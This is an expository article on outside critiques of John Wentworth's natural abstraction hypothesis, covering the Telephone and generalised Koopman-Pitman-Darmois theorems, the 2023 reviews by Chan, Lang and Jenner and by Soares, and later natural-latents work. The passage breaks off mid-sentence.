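# Outside critiques of the natural abstraction hypothesis

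## The hypothesis and the first doubts about it, up to early 2023

The natural abstraction hypothesis is the claim that the world has good small summaries and that many different minds, human and artificial, learn to use the same ones. John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want them to pursue), has developed it since about 2020, mostly in posts on the forum LessWrong. He opened his project on it in 2021 with the post *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, where he described it as an empirical claim that nobody yet had the tools to test. Other researchers have since questioned whether his mathematics supports it, whether the shared concepts are as distinct from one another as it requires, and whether the right summary depends on who is summarising. Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner published the most detailed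 critique, *Natural Abstractions* (hereafter the 2023 review), in March 2023. They broke the hypothesis into separate claims and asked what supports each one.

### What an abstraction is

An abstraction is a summary of a system that drops most of its detail and keeps what certain predictions require. The 2023 review gives the example, adapted from Wentworth, of a computer running a program. At the lowest level, the computer is electrons moving through chips, far too many to follow. Someone who tracks only the voltages at various points on the chips discards nearly all of that detail but can still predict most of what the computer will do almost as well. Discarding the exact voltages as well leaves an idealised logic circuit. The details that such abstractions omit occasionally affect the behaviour being predicted, but this happens rarely with good abstractions.

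Most ways of throwing information away are useless, and which details are worth keeping depends on what one wants to predict. This seems to be a problem for the hypothesis, since minds with different purposes might keep different details. Wentworth answers that distant parts of the world mostly do not affect each other in ways that anyone could feasibly predict. When a mouse flees a cat, the movement of a single hair on the cat is lost in noise long before it could affect the mouse, but the cat's position and direction of movement matter a great deal. They would matter just as much to an animal with a very different goal. So only a few stable quantities carry over any distance, and any mind that deals with the cat from a distance needs them.

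Wentworth uses a cleaner example from physics in the 2021 project post. Balls bounce around in a sealed box without losing energy. Any small uncertainty about their starting positions grows until an observer can no longer usefully predict where they are, but the total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box stay fixed. Those three quantities are all the observer can still know later, and physicists build the ideal gas law from them.

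It is unclear how far this extends beyond gases. Chan and colleagues think abstractions are clearly natural in a weak sense, because most possible summaries are so useless that no reasonable system would learn them. They find it much less clear how far the summaries of different systems overlap, and the evidence they collected is mixed. People often pick up one another's concepts from one or two examples, the chess program AlphaZero learned human chess concepts, and separately trained image-recognition networks often develop similar internal circuits. But McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) found that different training runs of the language model BERT generalised differently, and Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) found that networks with the same architecture and order of training data still learned different representations of a task from group theory.

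### Four terms

The arguments rest on some vocabulary from probability and information theory.

Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It is written I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X) is the initial uncertainty about X and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty left after learning Y. In *Abstractions as Redundant Information* (2022), Wentworth considers a coin flip and a slip of paper that records the result. The two share exactly one bit if the slip is always right, and about 0.53 bits if it is wrong a tenth of the time.

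A Markov chain is a sequence of variables in which each depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it. One example is the party game in which players whisper a message down a line. *The Telephone Theorem* (2021), Wentworth's result on what survives such a chain in the long run, is named after that game. Information about the first message can only shrink as it is passed on. Suppose each player passes on the result of a coin flip and gets it wrong a tenth of the time. The second player's version then carries about 0.32 bits about the original flip, and the tenth player's carries less than 0.01.

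A sufficient statistic is a summary of data that predicts a chosen target as well as the full data does. For example, the number of heads in a hundred flips is as useful for estimating a coin's bias as the complete list of results.

A latent variable explains why observed variables are related but is not directly observed. For instance, the overall speed of a spinning gear explains why patches of metal on its opposite sides move in step.

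### Two hypotheses and nine claims

Wentworth had divided his hypothesis into three claims. The first was that the information about a physical system that matters far away fits in a small summary, the second that humans use these summaries in everyday thought, and the third that a wide variety of other minds converge on them. Chan and colleagues divided the hypothesis differently, because they thought people were confusing a claim about minds with a claim about mathematics. Their Universality Hypothesis is that most cognitive systems learn and use similar abstractions. Their Redundant Information Hypothesis is that natural abstractions are functions of information that can be found in many separate parts of a system. Either could be true without the other, since minds might share concepts that no formula about redundancy describes, or redundancy might identify something real that different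 minds divide into different concepts.

Under these two headings, with one background assumption, the review has nine claims. A rotating gear illustrates all of them.

- 0: The universe allows good abstractions at all. A gear contains an enormous number of atoms, but to predict what the gearbox will do one needs little more than the gear's angle of rotation.
- 1a: Most cognitive systems draw on the same small pool of information. One system may track the gear's position and speed, another its mass, another its temperature. None tracks the thermal motion of one particular atom inside it.
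- 1b: The abstractions that systems form from this pool are roughly discrete. Speed is one and temperature is another, with no smooth range of blends between them.
- 1c: General-purpose minds can learn all of the natural abstractions. Someone who had never met a gear would grasp "speed of rotation" quickly once gears became relevant, as a person who first sees snow as an adult needs only a few examples. The caveat is that a larger mind might track more detail than a human brain can handle.
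- 1d: Humans and machine-learning models both belong to the class of systems that use natural abstractions, so both would come to represent the gear's speed. Humans need not already use every natural abstraction there is.
- 2a: Natural abstractions are functions of redundant information. Any small patch of the gear yields the speed of rotation, from the average velocity of the patch's atoms and its distance from the axis. No distant patch yields the velocity of one given atom.
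- 2b: Mathematics can make "redundant" exact, either through a procedure of repeated resampling or through minimal latents. Both definitions should keep the gear's speed and drop the rattling of its atoms. Wentworth told the reviewers that he was less confident of this claim than of most of the others.
- 2c: Most information is not redundant. Nearly everything there is to know about the gear's atoms is local rattle.
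- 2d: Locality, noise and chaos explain why. The jitter of one patch can reach a distant patch only through many layers of metal, and some of the information goes missing at each layer.

The term "most cognitive systems" has no settled definition. The reviewers report that Wentworth's working answer was "distributed systems produced by local selection pressures", which was meant to include evolved brains and trained networks.

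Claim 1a does not guarantee shared concepts, but it sounds as if it does, which makes claim 1b easy to overlook. The reviewers show the gap with a system that tracks only the sum aω + bT, where ω is the gear's speed of rotation, T is its temperature, and a and b are fixed numbers. This system satisfies claim 1a because it uses nothing from outside the small pool, but it lacks the concept of speed. If a and b both equal 1, it cannot distinguish a gear at speed 10 and temperature 20 from a gear at speed 20 and temperature 10. Because a and b can vary smoothly, there is a continuous family of such concepts, each keeping slightly different information, so two minds could draw on the same pool and still have no concept in common.

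Redundancy does not exclude the mixture either, because any patch of the gear reveals both ω and T, and therefore aω + bT. Under claim 2a, every natural abstraction is a function of redundant information, but a function of redundant information need not be a natural abstraction. Some other criterion has to distinguish speed and temperature from their mixtures. The reviewers do not require concepts to be perfectly discrete. Minds with different values and surroundings may do best with slightly different versions of a concept, and claim 1b requires only that the variation be small enough that neighbouring concepts do not overlap.

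### What alignment stands to gain, and how far Wentworth thought he had got

People care about trees, music and other people, and nobody can write down what they want as a list of quantum states. If AI systems form the same concepts as humans, researchers have a much better chance of finding those concepts inside a network and directing the system at one of them. In the luckiest case, human values would themselves be a natural abstraction, and even crude alignment methods might work. If AI concepts are alien, researchers first have to get human concepts into the system. Wentworth later drew the same contrast in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, which compares his views with those of the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. He wrote that if natural abstraction works, most human concepts can be translated faithfully and reasonably briefly into a strong AI's internal terms.

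In his September 2021 update on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, he reported that his first approach, using linear approximations, had failed because looking at a small region of a system does not show what chaos will erase. He still felt "very close to the first big milestone", a program that would take in a low-level simulation and return its natural abstractions.

The phrase "basically proven" comes from *Abstractions as Redundant Information*, of February 2022. Wentworth applied it to the first part of his hypothesis, that for most physical systems a summary much lower-dimensional than the system itself can hold the information relevant far away. He made this conditional on the proofs holding up, said he was aiming at a physicist's standard of rigour and expected subtle errors, and noted that he had not yet dealt with the "dimension" of the summary. Chan and colleagues rejected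 the phrase because of this last gap, since the claim is that the summary has low dimension. The other phrase dates from August 2022, when Wentworth proposed a tool for reading abstractions out of trained networks and wrote that "the core theory of natural abstractions is now 80% nailed down". Chan and colleagues were not convinced of that either, and counted several open questions as part of the core.

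In *The Plan* (2022), his annual progress report, Wentworth judged that theory had moved considerably faster than he expected and its application slightly slower. He and Jeffery Andrade had tried to compute natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a simple simulation on a grid, and the attempt "basically did not work". A narrower experiment on an image-generating network went well, but he had written up neither. He said that theory running ahead of practice can be a sign of theory losing touch with reality, though he thought the gap was still too small to worry about. The reviewers were already worried about it. Almost two years after Wentworth had announced a project to test the hypothesis, the hypothesis still had no major empirical test.

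### Criticism before the review

One early doubt, from a commenter on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, was whether the world contains only one natural set of useful abstractions. The commenter accepted that useful abstractions exist but observed that alignment becomes much easier only if the set is unique. As evidence against uniqueness, the commenter cited competing scientific schools, which describe the same phenomena in different terms. This evidence is suggestive at most, because rival schools may simply reflect unfinished science. The commenter was still fairly hopeful, because an AI might learn a manageable number of useful abstractions that included the human ones.

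Charlie Steiner's *Take 4* (2022) applied the worry to human values, the concept that matters most to alignment. The easy plan is to find the AI's "human values" abstraction and make it the AI's goal. Steiner pointed out that this could fail because there are too many natural abstractions of human values, as well as because there are none. People talk about one another in many different vocabularies, each with its own building blocks, and more than one of the resulting concepts is called "human values". If any of them is natural, it seems just as plausible that nearly all of them are, and they may even form a continuum. Steiner still saw some use in the hypothesis, since the structure of the world would provide most of the information needed to specify a goal. But it would no longer provide almost all of it, so researchers would have to choose their examples more carefully and hold the results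 to a higher standard.

In *Take 5*, Steiner added that a neural network might never learn an abstraction, even one that is available and useful. Once the network has found one way to solve a problem, a second way doesn't raise its score, so training does little to produce one. Chan and colleagues read Steiner's two posts as challenges to claim 1b, that abstractions are roughly discrete, and to claim 1c, that general minds can learn them all. The gear example illustrates the problem in *Take 4*. If "human values" resembles aω + bT, with a different a and b in each human vocabulary, then an AI may learn a natural version other than the one its designers had in mind.

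*Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions*, a short reply whose author labelled it "unconfident", argues that naturalness comes in degrees. A concept is more natural the more strongly efficient learning algorithms favour it and the more simply it fits into efficient representations of the world. AI systems will tend to use the most natural version of a concept, so the many others need not matter much. For human values, the author started from the values that fully informed people would be happy to see a powerful system pursue, and guessed that the most natural abstraction is a minimal model of what these values have in common, rather than the values themselves.

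A commenter objected that this seemed to concede the point. The post had concluded that there was no stumbling block, but a difference between the concept an AI would learn and the values people want it to pursue would be one. The reply in the thread was that the minimal model captures what the various specific models of human values share. When asked what anyone could do with such a model, its defender said it would be "existentially safe" as a target for optimisation, but gave no argument. The reply weakens Steiner's claim that the sheer number of candidates is a problem, but learning algorithms and people may still rank the candidates differently. If the candidates form a continuum, the top-ranked one may also have close rivals that differ in ways people care about.

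According to a summary by Chan and colleagues, Steve Byrnes, another alignment researcher, argued that work on natural abstractions does not address the most important bottlenecks in alignment. He could be right even if all nine claims were true.

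## What the two proved theorems show, and what they do not: the 2023 reviews

Wentworth published most of his mathematics as proof sketches in forum posts. Chan and colleagues turned two of the sketches into precise theorems with full proofs. Chan proved the Telephone theorem, and Lang proved a generalisation of the Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem, a classical result in statistics. Wentworth's claims about redundant information and minimal latents remained sketches, and he told the reviewers that the opening theorem of his 2022 post on redundant information had a faulty proof and might be false. Later in March 2023, Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published a separate review based on long conversations with Wentworth.

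### The Telephone theorem

*The Telephone Theorem* uses the example of someone measuring a toaster's temperature from the air some distance away. The toaster is the original message, and each layer of air around it passes on what it received from the layer inside. Each layer has to be a Markov blanket, meaning that nothing inside it can affect anything outside it except through the layer itself. The nested layers then form a Markov chain X₀ → X₁ → X₂ → …, where X₀ is the toaster.

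Chan and colleagues' formal version of the theorem concerns the conditional distribution P(X₀|Xₙ), the probability of each possible starting state given only layer n. This distribution is a sufficient statistic, so someone predicting X₀ can keep it and discard everything else about the layer. It also converges as n grows, so far enough along the chain, the distribution computed from one layer is almost certain to be very close to the one computed from any later layer.

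The coin-flip game of telephone, where each player errs a tenth of the time, is an example of this. After n steps, the message matches the original with probability (1 + 0.8ⁿ)/2.

| Steps | Probability that the message is right | Bits about the original flip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.008 |
| 20 | 0.506 | 0.0001 |

The listener's conditional distribution drifts towards fifty-fifty, which is its limit.

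The proof starts from mutual information. Each layer gets all its information about X₀ from the layer before, so I(X₀;Xₙ) can never rise. It cannot fall below zero either. A quantity that never rises and has a floor must approach a limit, provided it starts out finite. So for any small amount ε there is a layer beyond which all the remaining losses together come to less than ε:

I(X₀;Xₙ) − I(X₀;Xₙ₊ₖ) < ε for every k.

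In a Markov chain, the left-hand side equals I(X₀;Xₙ|Xₙ₊ₖ), the information layer n adds about X₀ once layer n+k is known. This is close to zero, so predicting X₀ from both layers gives almost the same result as predicting it from layer n+k alone. Predicting from both also gives exactly the same result as predicting from layer n alone, because layer n+k adds nothing about X₀ once layer n is known. Hence P(X₀|Xₙ) ≈ P(X₀|Xₙ₊ₖ). Chan's full proof quantifies the approximation by showing that a small mutual information implies a small distance between the probability distributions.

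A commenter on *The Telephone Theorem*, in a self-described "uncharitable summary", called the mathematics "pretty tautological". One can always keep the conditional distribution, whatever the data, and the rest amounts to the fact that nobody can go on losing information forever. This summary is harsh but fair. The commenter also noted that the theorem fixes X₀ and summarises ever more distant layers to predict it, whereas a mind usually wants to summarise a nearby object to predict many distant things. The theorem does not show that such a mind can discard any detail of the nearby object.

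### Small summaries and exact constraints

Wentworth wanted much more from the theorem. A table of how the patches of wood in one part of a chair relate to those in another grows exponentially with the number of patches, so no program can find abstractions by brute force. On his reading, information carries over a long distance only where some quantity in one layer exactly equals a quantity in the next. A program could look for such equalities by solving equations, which is far easier. The reviewers thought the theorem was much narrower, and in an appendix they examined the claims that readers tend to add to it.

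Wentworth had cited the theorem as showing that distant parts of a system interact only through a "relatively low-dimensional summary", but the theorem puts no limit on the summary's size. Suppose the message is a string of 1,000 random bits and every player copies it perfectly. At every step, the mutual information is 1,000 bits and the conditional distribution P(X₀|Xₙ) puts all its weight on the correct string, so the theorem holds even though no information has been discarded. Written out in full, P(X₀|Xₙ) is far longer than the message, because it lists a probability for each of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible strings. The reviewers suspected that the notation hides this. Wentworth stated the theorem in terms of a function fₙ, and a reader who does not see that fₙ is just the conditional distribution can easily imagine a compact concept such as temperature.

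Wentworth conceded the point in a comment on the review, saying he had been "a bit overexcited" when he called the claim about low-dimensional summaries "basically proven". Intuitions from physics had led him for a while to treat deterministic constraints as more or less implying low dimension, which he now thought was "arguably not true in general at all". The intuition works for a gas, which conserves only a few quantities. But the theorem also applies to a perfect copying machine, which preserves everything it copies, so low dimension has to come from facts about the physical world that are not in the theorem. Chan and colleagues agreed with Wentworth that our universe has good low-dimensional summaries at large distances.

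The equality between neighbouring layers can fail at every finite step. The coin players' confidence, for example, is 0.9 after one step, 0.82 after two and 0.756 after three, and no two successive values are ever equal. The word "deterministic" also causes misunderstanding here. Wentworth's 2021 project update described all information as "either perfectly conserved or completely lost in the long run", and added that only deterministic constraints conserve it perfectly. A reader would naturally conclude that the equality eventually holds exactly, or at least holds more and more often.

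All the information about the coin eventually disappears, but *The Telephone Theorem* has an example in which information survives without any exact constraint. Someone cuts two new pieces of string to match an old one, throws the old one away, and repeats this with each new piece, making an independent random error in every cut. If the typical error is one millimetre, the average length of the 1,024 strings in the tenth layer differs from the ninth layer's average by about 0.03 millimetres. The averages never match exactly, but the differences shrink so fast that their combined effect stays below the typical error of a single cut. Measuring all the strings in a very late layer therefore still gives the original length to within about a millimetre. Wentworth gave this loophole its own section in the post, and the reviewers accepted that he understood it. They objected that later summaries,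 including his project update, left it out.

### The useful range

The theorem describes only what happens as the distance goes to infinity. Chan and colleagues return to the gear to explain why this matters. The gear's rotation speed is important to someone standing a few feet away, but noise hides it from someone in another galaxy, and by the heat death of the universe nothing will depend on it.

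The coin behaves the same way. A listener one step away has about half a bit of information about the original flip, and a listener five steps away can still guess it correctly two times in three. For this chain, the theorem gives only the limit, which is zero. It does not show how fast the information fades or which part fades last. It therefore cannot distinguish the gear's speed from the position of one of its atoms, since both have a limit of zero. An account of abstraction has to distinguish them, because people have a concept of the gear's speed but not of the atom's position.

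The reviewers think most interesting abstractions belong to this finite range, which raises questions that the limit theorems do not address, such as whether abstraction comes in distinct levels or changes gradually. They suggested looking for plateaus, stretches of the chain over which I(X₀;Xₙ) hardly falls. With the gear, information about individual atoms might vanish within a tiny distance, while the speed of rotation could still be determined from across a room.

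Wentworth had also told them about an unpublished result for finite systems. It starts with a set of variables that carry information about a target Y and removes them one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal loses the most information about Y. The total loss cannot exceed H(Y), the initial uncertainty about Y. With a target of 10 bits and 1,000 variables, at least one removal must therefore lose no more than 0.01 bits. At that point, removing any single remaining variable would lose very little, so whatever information the variables still carry about Y is nearly redundant. The hope was that abstractions would be found at such points. The argument does not guarantee this, because the small losses may come only after all the information about Y has gone.

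Wentworth said he "totally" agreed with the objection about infinite limits and had been concentrating on the finite case for a couple of months. He defended his sketches by saying that he had always expected the right theory to be about finite approximations and saw little point in polishing a formalism he would have to replace. One reviewer replied that most of his writing had suggested that much of the theoretical work was done. Wentworth granted that the finite case had "turned out to be more difficult than I expected". Two months later, Wentworth's *The Lightcone Theorem* (2023) described the Telephone theorem as his main foundation for the past year and a half and proposed a better one. His later formulation, natural latents, applies to finite systems.

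### Soares's review

Soares had hoped for a theory of this kind for years, and his model case is energy in an ideal gas. To predict the exact velocity of particle number 57 after a long time, a mind would have to know the starting conditions precisely enough and simulate every collision. Anyone who falls well short of that, whether human or superintelligent, can do no better than the Maxwell-Boltzmann distribution, a bell-shaped spread of velocities that depends on the average energy per particle. Being slightly cleverer than a physicist doesn't help, because there is no useful quantity to discover between the energy and the full simulation. Soares called it a "wild hope" that concepts such as "tree" and "window" are somewhat like this.

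Energy plays this role because the gas conserves it, but no similar conservation law applies to windows. Soares credits Wentworth with a weaker requirement that might cover both cases, which is that one can infer the quantity from its surroundings. A thermometer touches only a few particles but gives the temperature of the whole gas, and someone who forgot everything about one window could work out its probable height and tint from other windows. Soares finds this interesting but possibly circular, since one already needs the concept of a window to know which other objects to look at.

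He then examined a theorem that was meant to make the idea precise. It starts with infinitely many variables. A process repeatedly picks one and redraws its value at random, using the probabilities that the other variables imply. F is everything about the original values that this process never changes. According to the theorem, if someone knows F and takes any sequence of distinct variables, the information that the variables beyond the kth add about any given feature of the system with finite entropy falls to zero as k grows.

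Soares first tried a sequence that endlessly repeats one variable. The theorem fails there because a variable never stops being informative about itself. Wentworth answered that the sequence must not repeat. But a sequence without repeats eventually ends in any finite system, so a statement about its limit is empty. Soares then constructed an infinite example in which the mutual information in the limit differed from the limit of the mutual information in ever larger finite versions. Wentworth confirmed that this can happen, so one cannot simply treat the infinite theorem as an approximation to a very large finite system. Soares asked what he could then learn from the theorem about windows, when "there are only finitely many windows".

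Wentworth's theorem worked at infinity but gave nothing for any finite case. Soares didn't doubt that the theorem was true, but he considered this flaw fatal to it as it stood. He thought a repair plausible and wanted to see one. He had no objection to a physicist's standard of rigour, but physicists' equations often have the reverse problem, working well in finite cases and breaking down when a mathematician takes them to infinity. His conversations with Wentworth took place about a year before Chan and colleagues published the same objection to a different theorem, so the objection is unlikely to rest on a misreading of a single post.

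Soares also accused Wentworth of overselling his theorems. In Soares's experience, Wentworth made ambitious claims in English and cited theorems to support them, but the theorems were suggestive at best, and only to someone who already had Wentworth's intuitions. Soares wondered whether Wentworth had only meant that the theorems were suggestive, but Wentworth read a draft and rejected this charitable interpretation.

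One commenter disagreed with the charge, having asked Wentworth about his progress every month or two and regularly heard that the mathematics was not yet robust. The commenter felt "very non-mislead", but allowed that someone who relied more on the posts might have formed a different impression. Soares replied that Wentworth had given him such caveats too and had oversold the results anyway. Wentworth said that his estimate of how widely his mathematics applied was at a peak when he talked with Soares, and that he had definitely underestimated the difficulty of the finite case, but he doubted that this explained the whole disagreement. The public record gives Soares some support, since the phrases "basically proven" and "80% nailed down" appeared in posts.

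On the hypothesis itself, Soares guessed that a notion of natural abstraction loose enough to include windows would admit very many abstractions, and that which of them a mind used would depend heavily on its architecture, training and objectives. This is close to Steiner's worry, and it would remain even if someone repaired the theorems.

### The generalised Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem

The other theorem concerns the form of a probability distribution that has a small sufficient statistic. Anyone estimating the mean and variance of a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, needs only two numbers from the data, the sample mean and the sample variance, however many observations there are. For the Cauchy distribution, which looks similar but has much heavier tails, no summary of fixed size is enough. The classical theorem explains the difference. For independent draws from one distribution,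 a sufficient statistic of fixed size exists only if that distribution belongs to an exponential family, which means that the probability of the data X given the parameters Θ has the form

P(X|Θ) = (1/Z(Θ)) · exp( f(Θ) · Σ g(Xᵢ) ) · Π h(Xᵢ).

Here Z(Θ) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The data and the parameters appear together only in the exponent, where the data enter as a single sum. Coin flips fit this form. If a coin lands heads with probability p, a particular sequence of n flips with k heads has probability pᵏ(1−p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, which equals (1−p)ⁿ · exp(k · log(p/(1−p))). The sum in the exponent is k, the number of heads. Cook (2020), in *Sufficient statistic paradox*, reports that the statistician Persi Diaconis saw a kind of paradox in requiring this form, because exponential families are a restricted class and modern statistics works with far richer ones.

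In *Generalizing Koopman-Pitman-Darmois*, Wentworth dropped the requirement that the draws be independent and identically distributed. He required only that the variables form a sparse network, in which each interacts directly with only a few others. If such a system has a sufficient statistic of D numbers, most of its distribution must take the exponential form. Fewer than k²D variables can be exceptions, where k is the largest number of variables in any one variable's Markov blanket. For a network wired like a simple logic circuit, k is 6. If a million variables in such a network had a sufficient statistic of ten numbers, fewer than 360 could be exceptions.

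A commenter on the post asked what "dimension" means here, since any summary can be shrunk to a single number by interleaving the digits of its real numbers. This does not refute the theorem, because Wentworth's proof uses derivatives and interleaving digits is not smooth. It does show that the theorem needs conditions on how well-behaved the summary is, and Chan and colleagues left some of these for later clarification.

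Another reader of *Generalizing Koopman-Pitman-Darmois* summarised the result and said they did not quite understand what Wentworth wanted to use it for. Wentworth wanted a compact way to store abstractions. Even when an abstraction is simple, the distribution of all the low-level details given that abstraction may be very complicated. If that distribution always belonged to an exponential family, a program could store a few functions and weights instead of the whole distribution.

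Wentworth applied the theorem to the resampling process. He treated the system's original state as the parameters, its state after endless resampling as the data, and the information that resampling preserves as the sufficient statistic. This works only if the preserved information is low-dimensional and the resampled system forms a sparse network. Wentworth had no proof of low dimension. For sparseness he relied on a further theorem, and in his 2022 update to *The Plan* he was still hopeful about its proof. By the time of the review he had found that the proof was wrong, and he told Chan and colleagues that he put an 80% chance on the whole statement being false. The generalised theorem still holds, but nobody has connected it to abstraction.

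Soares thought that the theorem would explain little even with the connection in place. He distinguished Θ, the information that makes distant parts of a system independent, from G, a small summary of what some local data reveal about Θ. For the gear, Θ is the speed of rotation and G is the calculation of that speed from a patch of metal. Wentworth had argued that the exponential form follows once Θ is small. Soares replied that the theorem depends on a small G existing, and that assuming one is close to assuming the conclusion. The Cauchy distribution supports his point, since its centre is a single number and yet no summary of fixed size captures what the data reveal about it. Soares wanted to know why the world so often allows such summaries. Wentworth agreed that this was "a great big gap in the current theorems", and said he had kept forgetting to distinguish Θ from G.

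## Gaps in the definitions, and the attempts to close them, 2023 to 2026

The Telephone theorem needs a chain of layers, and choosing different layers can give a different abstraction. Wentworth wanted a definition that needs only a set of variables and the probabilities connecting them, and he proposed two, one based on resampling and one on minimal latents. Chan and colleagues objected that both still depend on how one divides the system into variables and leave out how a mind stores information.

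### Two definitions of redundant information

Suppose someone flips a coin, writes the result on three slips of paper and adds a random doodle to each. The resampling process that Soares examined would redraw one slip at a time, based on the other two. Those two slips show the result of the flip, so it stays the same, but they contain no information about the third slip's doodle, so the doodle changes. After many rounds, only the result of the flip is left from the original slips. Wentworth first defined redundant information as whatever survives this process indefinitely. Its amount is I(X⁰;X^∞), the mutual information between the original variables and the endlessly resampled ones. For the slips, this is one bit.

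The second definition is of the minimal latent. Among all the latent variables that make the parts of a system independent of one another, it is the one whose information all the others contain. In the example of the slips, the minimal latent is the result of the flip. The result together with the first doodle would also make the slips independent, but the doodle is unnecessary.

Wentworth gave an argument connecting the two definitions. Someone who knows every slip but one has only one unknown left, so "all the slips but one" is itself a latent that makes the slips independent. The minimal latent must therefore be computable from the remaining slips, whichever one is missing, so redrawing a single slip cannot change it. He argued in a similar way that the summaries in the Telephone theorem survive resampling, because they can be read from many layers and a redraw changes at most one. The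 reviewers considered both arguments informal and were unsure whether the second would become a proof. It was also unclear in what sense the resampled variables converge, and nobody had shown that minimal latents exist in a wide range of realistic systems.

Noise causes problems for the first definition. If each slip is wrong a tenth of the time, any resampling may change a result, and endless resampling erases all trace of the original flip. This happens in every finite system where all combinations of values are possible, so the definition shares the theorems' problem with infinite limits. In a system made of identical pairs of variables, the definition fails in the opposite way and counts every detail as redundant. Resampling several variables at once would prevent that, but the reviewers knew of no principled way to choose how many.

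A commenter on the review asked about the number three, which is about as natural as a concept can be. A rug, a sweater and a bottle of water on a floor make three objects, but none of them alone contains any information about "three", so it is hard to see where the redundancy would lie.

### The choice of variables

Chan and colleagues made their objection about variables with two particles. To put numbers on it, let the particles' positions on a line, X₁ and X₂, be jointly Gaussian with variance 1 and correlation 0.8. They share

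I(X₁;X₂) = −½ log₂(1 − 0.8²) ≈ 0.74 bits.

One can describe the same system by its centre of mass, C = (X₁ + X₂)/2, and the separation, D = X₁ − X₂. C and D are jointly Gaussian and their covariance is ½(Var X₁ − Var X₂) = 0, so they are independent. A latent that makes the positions independent must carry at least 0.74 bits about them, whereas C and D need no latent. Physicists use both descriptions. Simpler changes, such as adding copies of a variable or merging several into one, also alter the amount of redundancy.

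Wentworth replied that physical locality fixes the division. Physics acts between neighbouring patches of space and time, and an agent's senses do not normally give it variables that mix five distant patches. People can still describe the inside of each patch in different ways, but he thought this freedom made no difference to the abstractions. Jenner was tentatively sceptical. He thought it very reasonable to describe a large number of particles by their centre of mass and their distances from it, a description that mixes all of them. He also pointed out that many small transformations on overlapping neighbourhoods can add up to one that involves the whole system.

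A physicist in the comments described a similar problem in quantum mechanics. Some researchers define the branches of a wavefunction, roughly the separate classical histories within it, by looking for variables recorded in many separate regions. They also need a preferred set of variables, which they take from locality. The branches must stay the same under any operation inside one patch of space, but not under operations that mix patches. The parallel shows that Wentworth's answer is respectable. But the physicist was looking for variables that behave classically, whether or not any mind would find them interesting. Locality also does not settle how large the patches should be, and merging two neighbours into one variable hides whatever they shared.

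### The same information in another form

Mutual information doesn't measure how hard it is to work out one variable from another. The reviewers' extreme case is a one-way permutation, a reversible scrambling function f that is easy to compute but practically impossible to undo. If X is a string of 256 random bits, then I(X;f(X)) = H(X) = 256 bits, the maximum possible, even though someone who has f(X) cannot recover X in practice.

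An AI could therefore have all of a person's information about trees in a form that nobody could translate. If the hypothesis is true, translation should be fairly easy, which is why it could help alignment. The reviewers doubted that this claim could even be stated using information theory alone. They thought the existing results might mostly carry over to a version of information theory with limits on computation, but that important changes were just as likely. Wentworth "totally" agreed, and said this had been his main work for the past month.

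Kosoy, who directs AI research at the organisation ALTER, later added that the agenda needs more learning theory, because whether all minds learn the same abstractions depends on which abstractions a mind can learn, from how much data and with how much computation. Kosoy also distinguished agents that come to believe in the same world from agents whose beliefs have the same internal structure. Only a shared structure would give them the same concepts.

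### The verdict on the nine claims

Chan and colleagues thought that many of the claims had substantial evidence, but that most of it came from intuition and examples. They advised readers not to treat the theorems as significant evidence for most of the claims.

| Claim | Mathematical support | Other support |
|---|---|---|
| 0: the universe allows good abstractions | None | Everyday examples; hardly anyone disputes a weak version |
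| 1a: minds draw on a small shared pool | None | The argument that only a few quantities matter at a distance; mixed evidence from networks |
| 1b: abstractions are roughly discrete | None | Intuition about cases such as speed and temperature |
| 1c: general minds can learn them all | None | People learn new concepts, such as snow, from a few examples |
| 1d: humans and machine-learning models use them | None | Human chess concepts in AlphaZero and similar findings, with counterexamples |
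| 2a: they are functions of redundant information | Sketches linking three definitions | The gear and similar examples |
| 2b: resampling or minimal latents make this exact | Definitions and sketches | Little; Wentworth himself was less confident here |
| 2c: most information is not redundant | None; the theorems do not limit the summary's size | Observation of the physical world |
| 2d: locality, noise and chaos explain why | Partial: information cannot grow along a chain | Informal physical reasoning |

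Claim 1b was in the worst position because the mathematics defined all the redundant information in a system at once and had no way to divide it into separate concepts, so nobody could even have stated the claim as a theorem. The Universality Hypothesis as a whole lacked a selection theorem, a result showing that training or evolution favours minds with natural abstractions.

The reviewers also criticised Wentworth's methods. They said he had run few experiments, stated his claims imprecisely and made little use of earlier research, although interpretability researchers were already comparing the concepts inside different networks. He had written that he hoped a mathematician would clean up his proofs, but nobody fully formalised the two main theorems for about a year and a half, until the reviewers did. The reviewers agreed that abstraction matters to alignment, but doubted that a theory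 of physical concepts such as "tree" would quickly yield definitions of "agency" or "optimiser", which seem more like mathematical concepts. Wentworth replied that his sketches were provisional and that academia rewards work that is easy to defend over work that finds the truth quickly. He conceded part of the criticism, adding that "being both precise and readable at the same time is hard, man". Jenner accepted much of Wentworth's reply but warned of the opposite danger, that people think about important problems for years and never produce a result anyone can use.

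### An experiment with handwritten digits

The reviewers also suggested an experiment on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, each an image of 784 pixels. A researcher would first train a model of how probable each image is. A second program would search for the minimal latent, the smallest summary of an image that makes its pixels independent. Ideally, this summary would record the digit and the handwriting style. Separately, the researcher would resample an image pixel by pixel and check whether the digit and style stayed the same. If both methods kept the same information, and people could recognise it, that would support the claims that abstractions are discrete, that machines share them and that redundancy describes them.

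Chan and colleagues offered this only as a starting point. The search involves 784 mutual-information terms, the learned probabilities would be wrong for some strange images, and a correct summary might still be unreadable. The second half also has the noise problem, since a long enough run may drift from one digit to another. Nobody appears to have published results from this proposal. Wentworth said he had made simple checks on MNIST networks in 2022, but those concerned information at a distance, not the two newer definitions.

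### Natural latents

The most developed repair is a paper by Wentworth and Lorell (2025), *Natural Latents*. It concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. Alice wants a guarantee that anyone who knows Bob's latent can work out hers. A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

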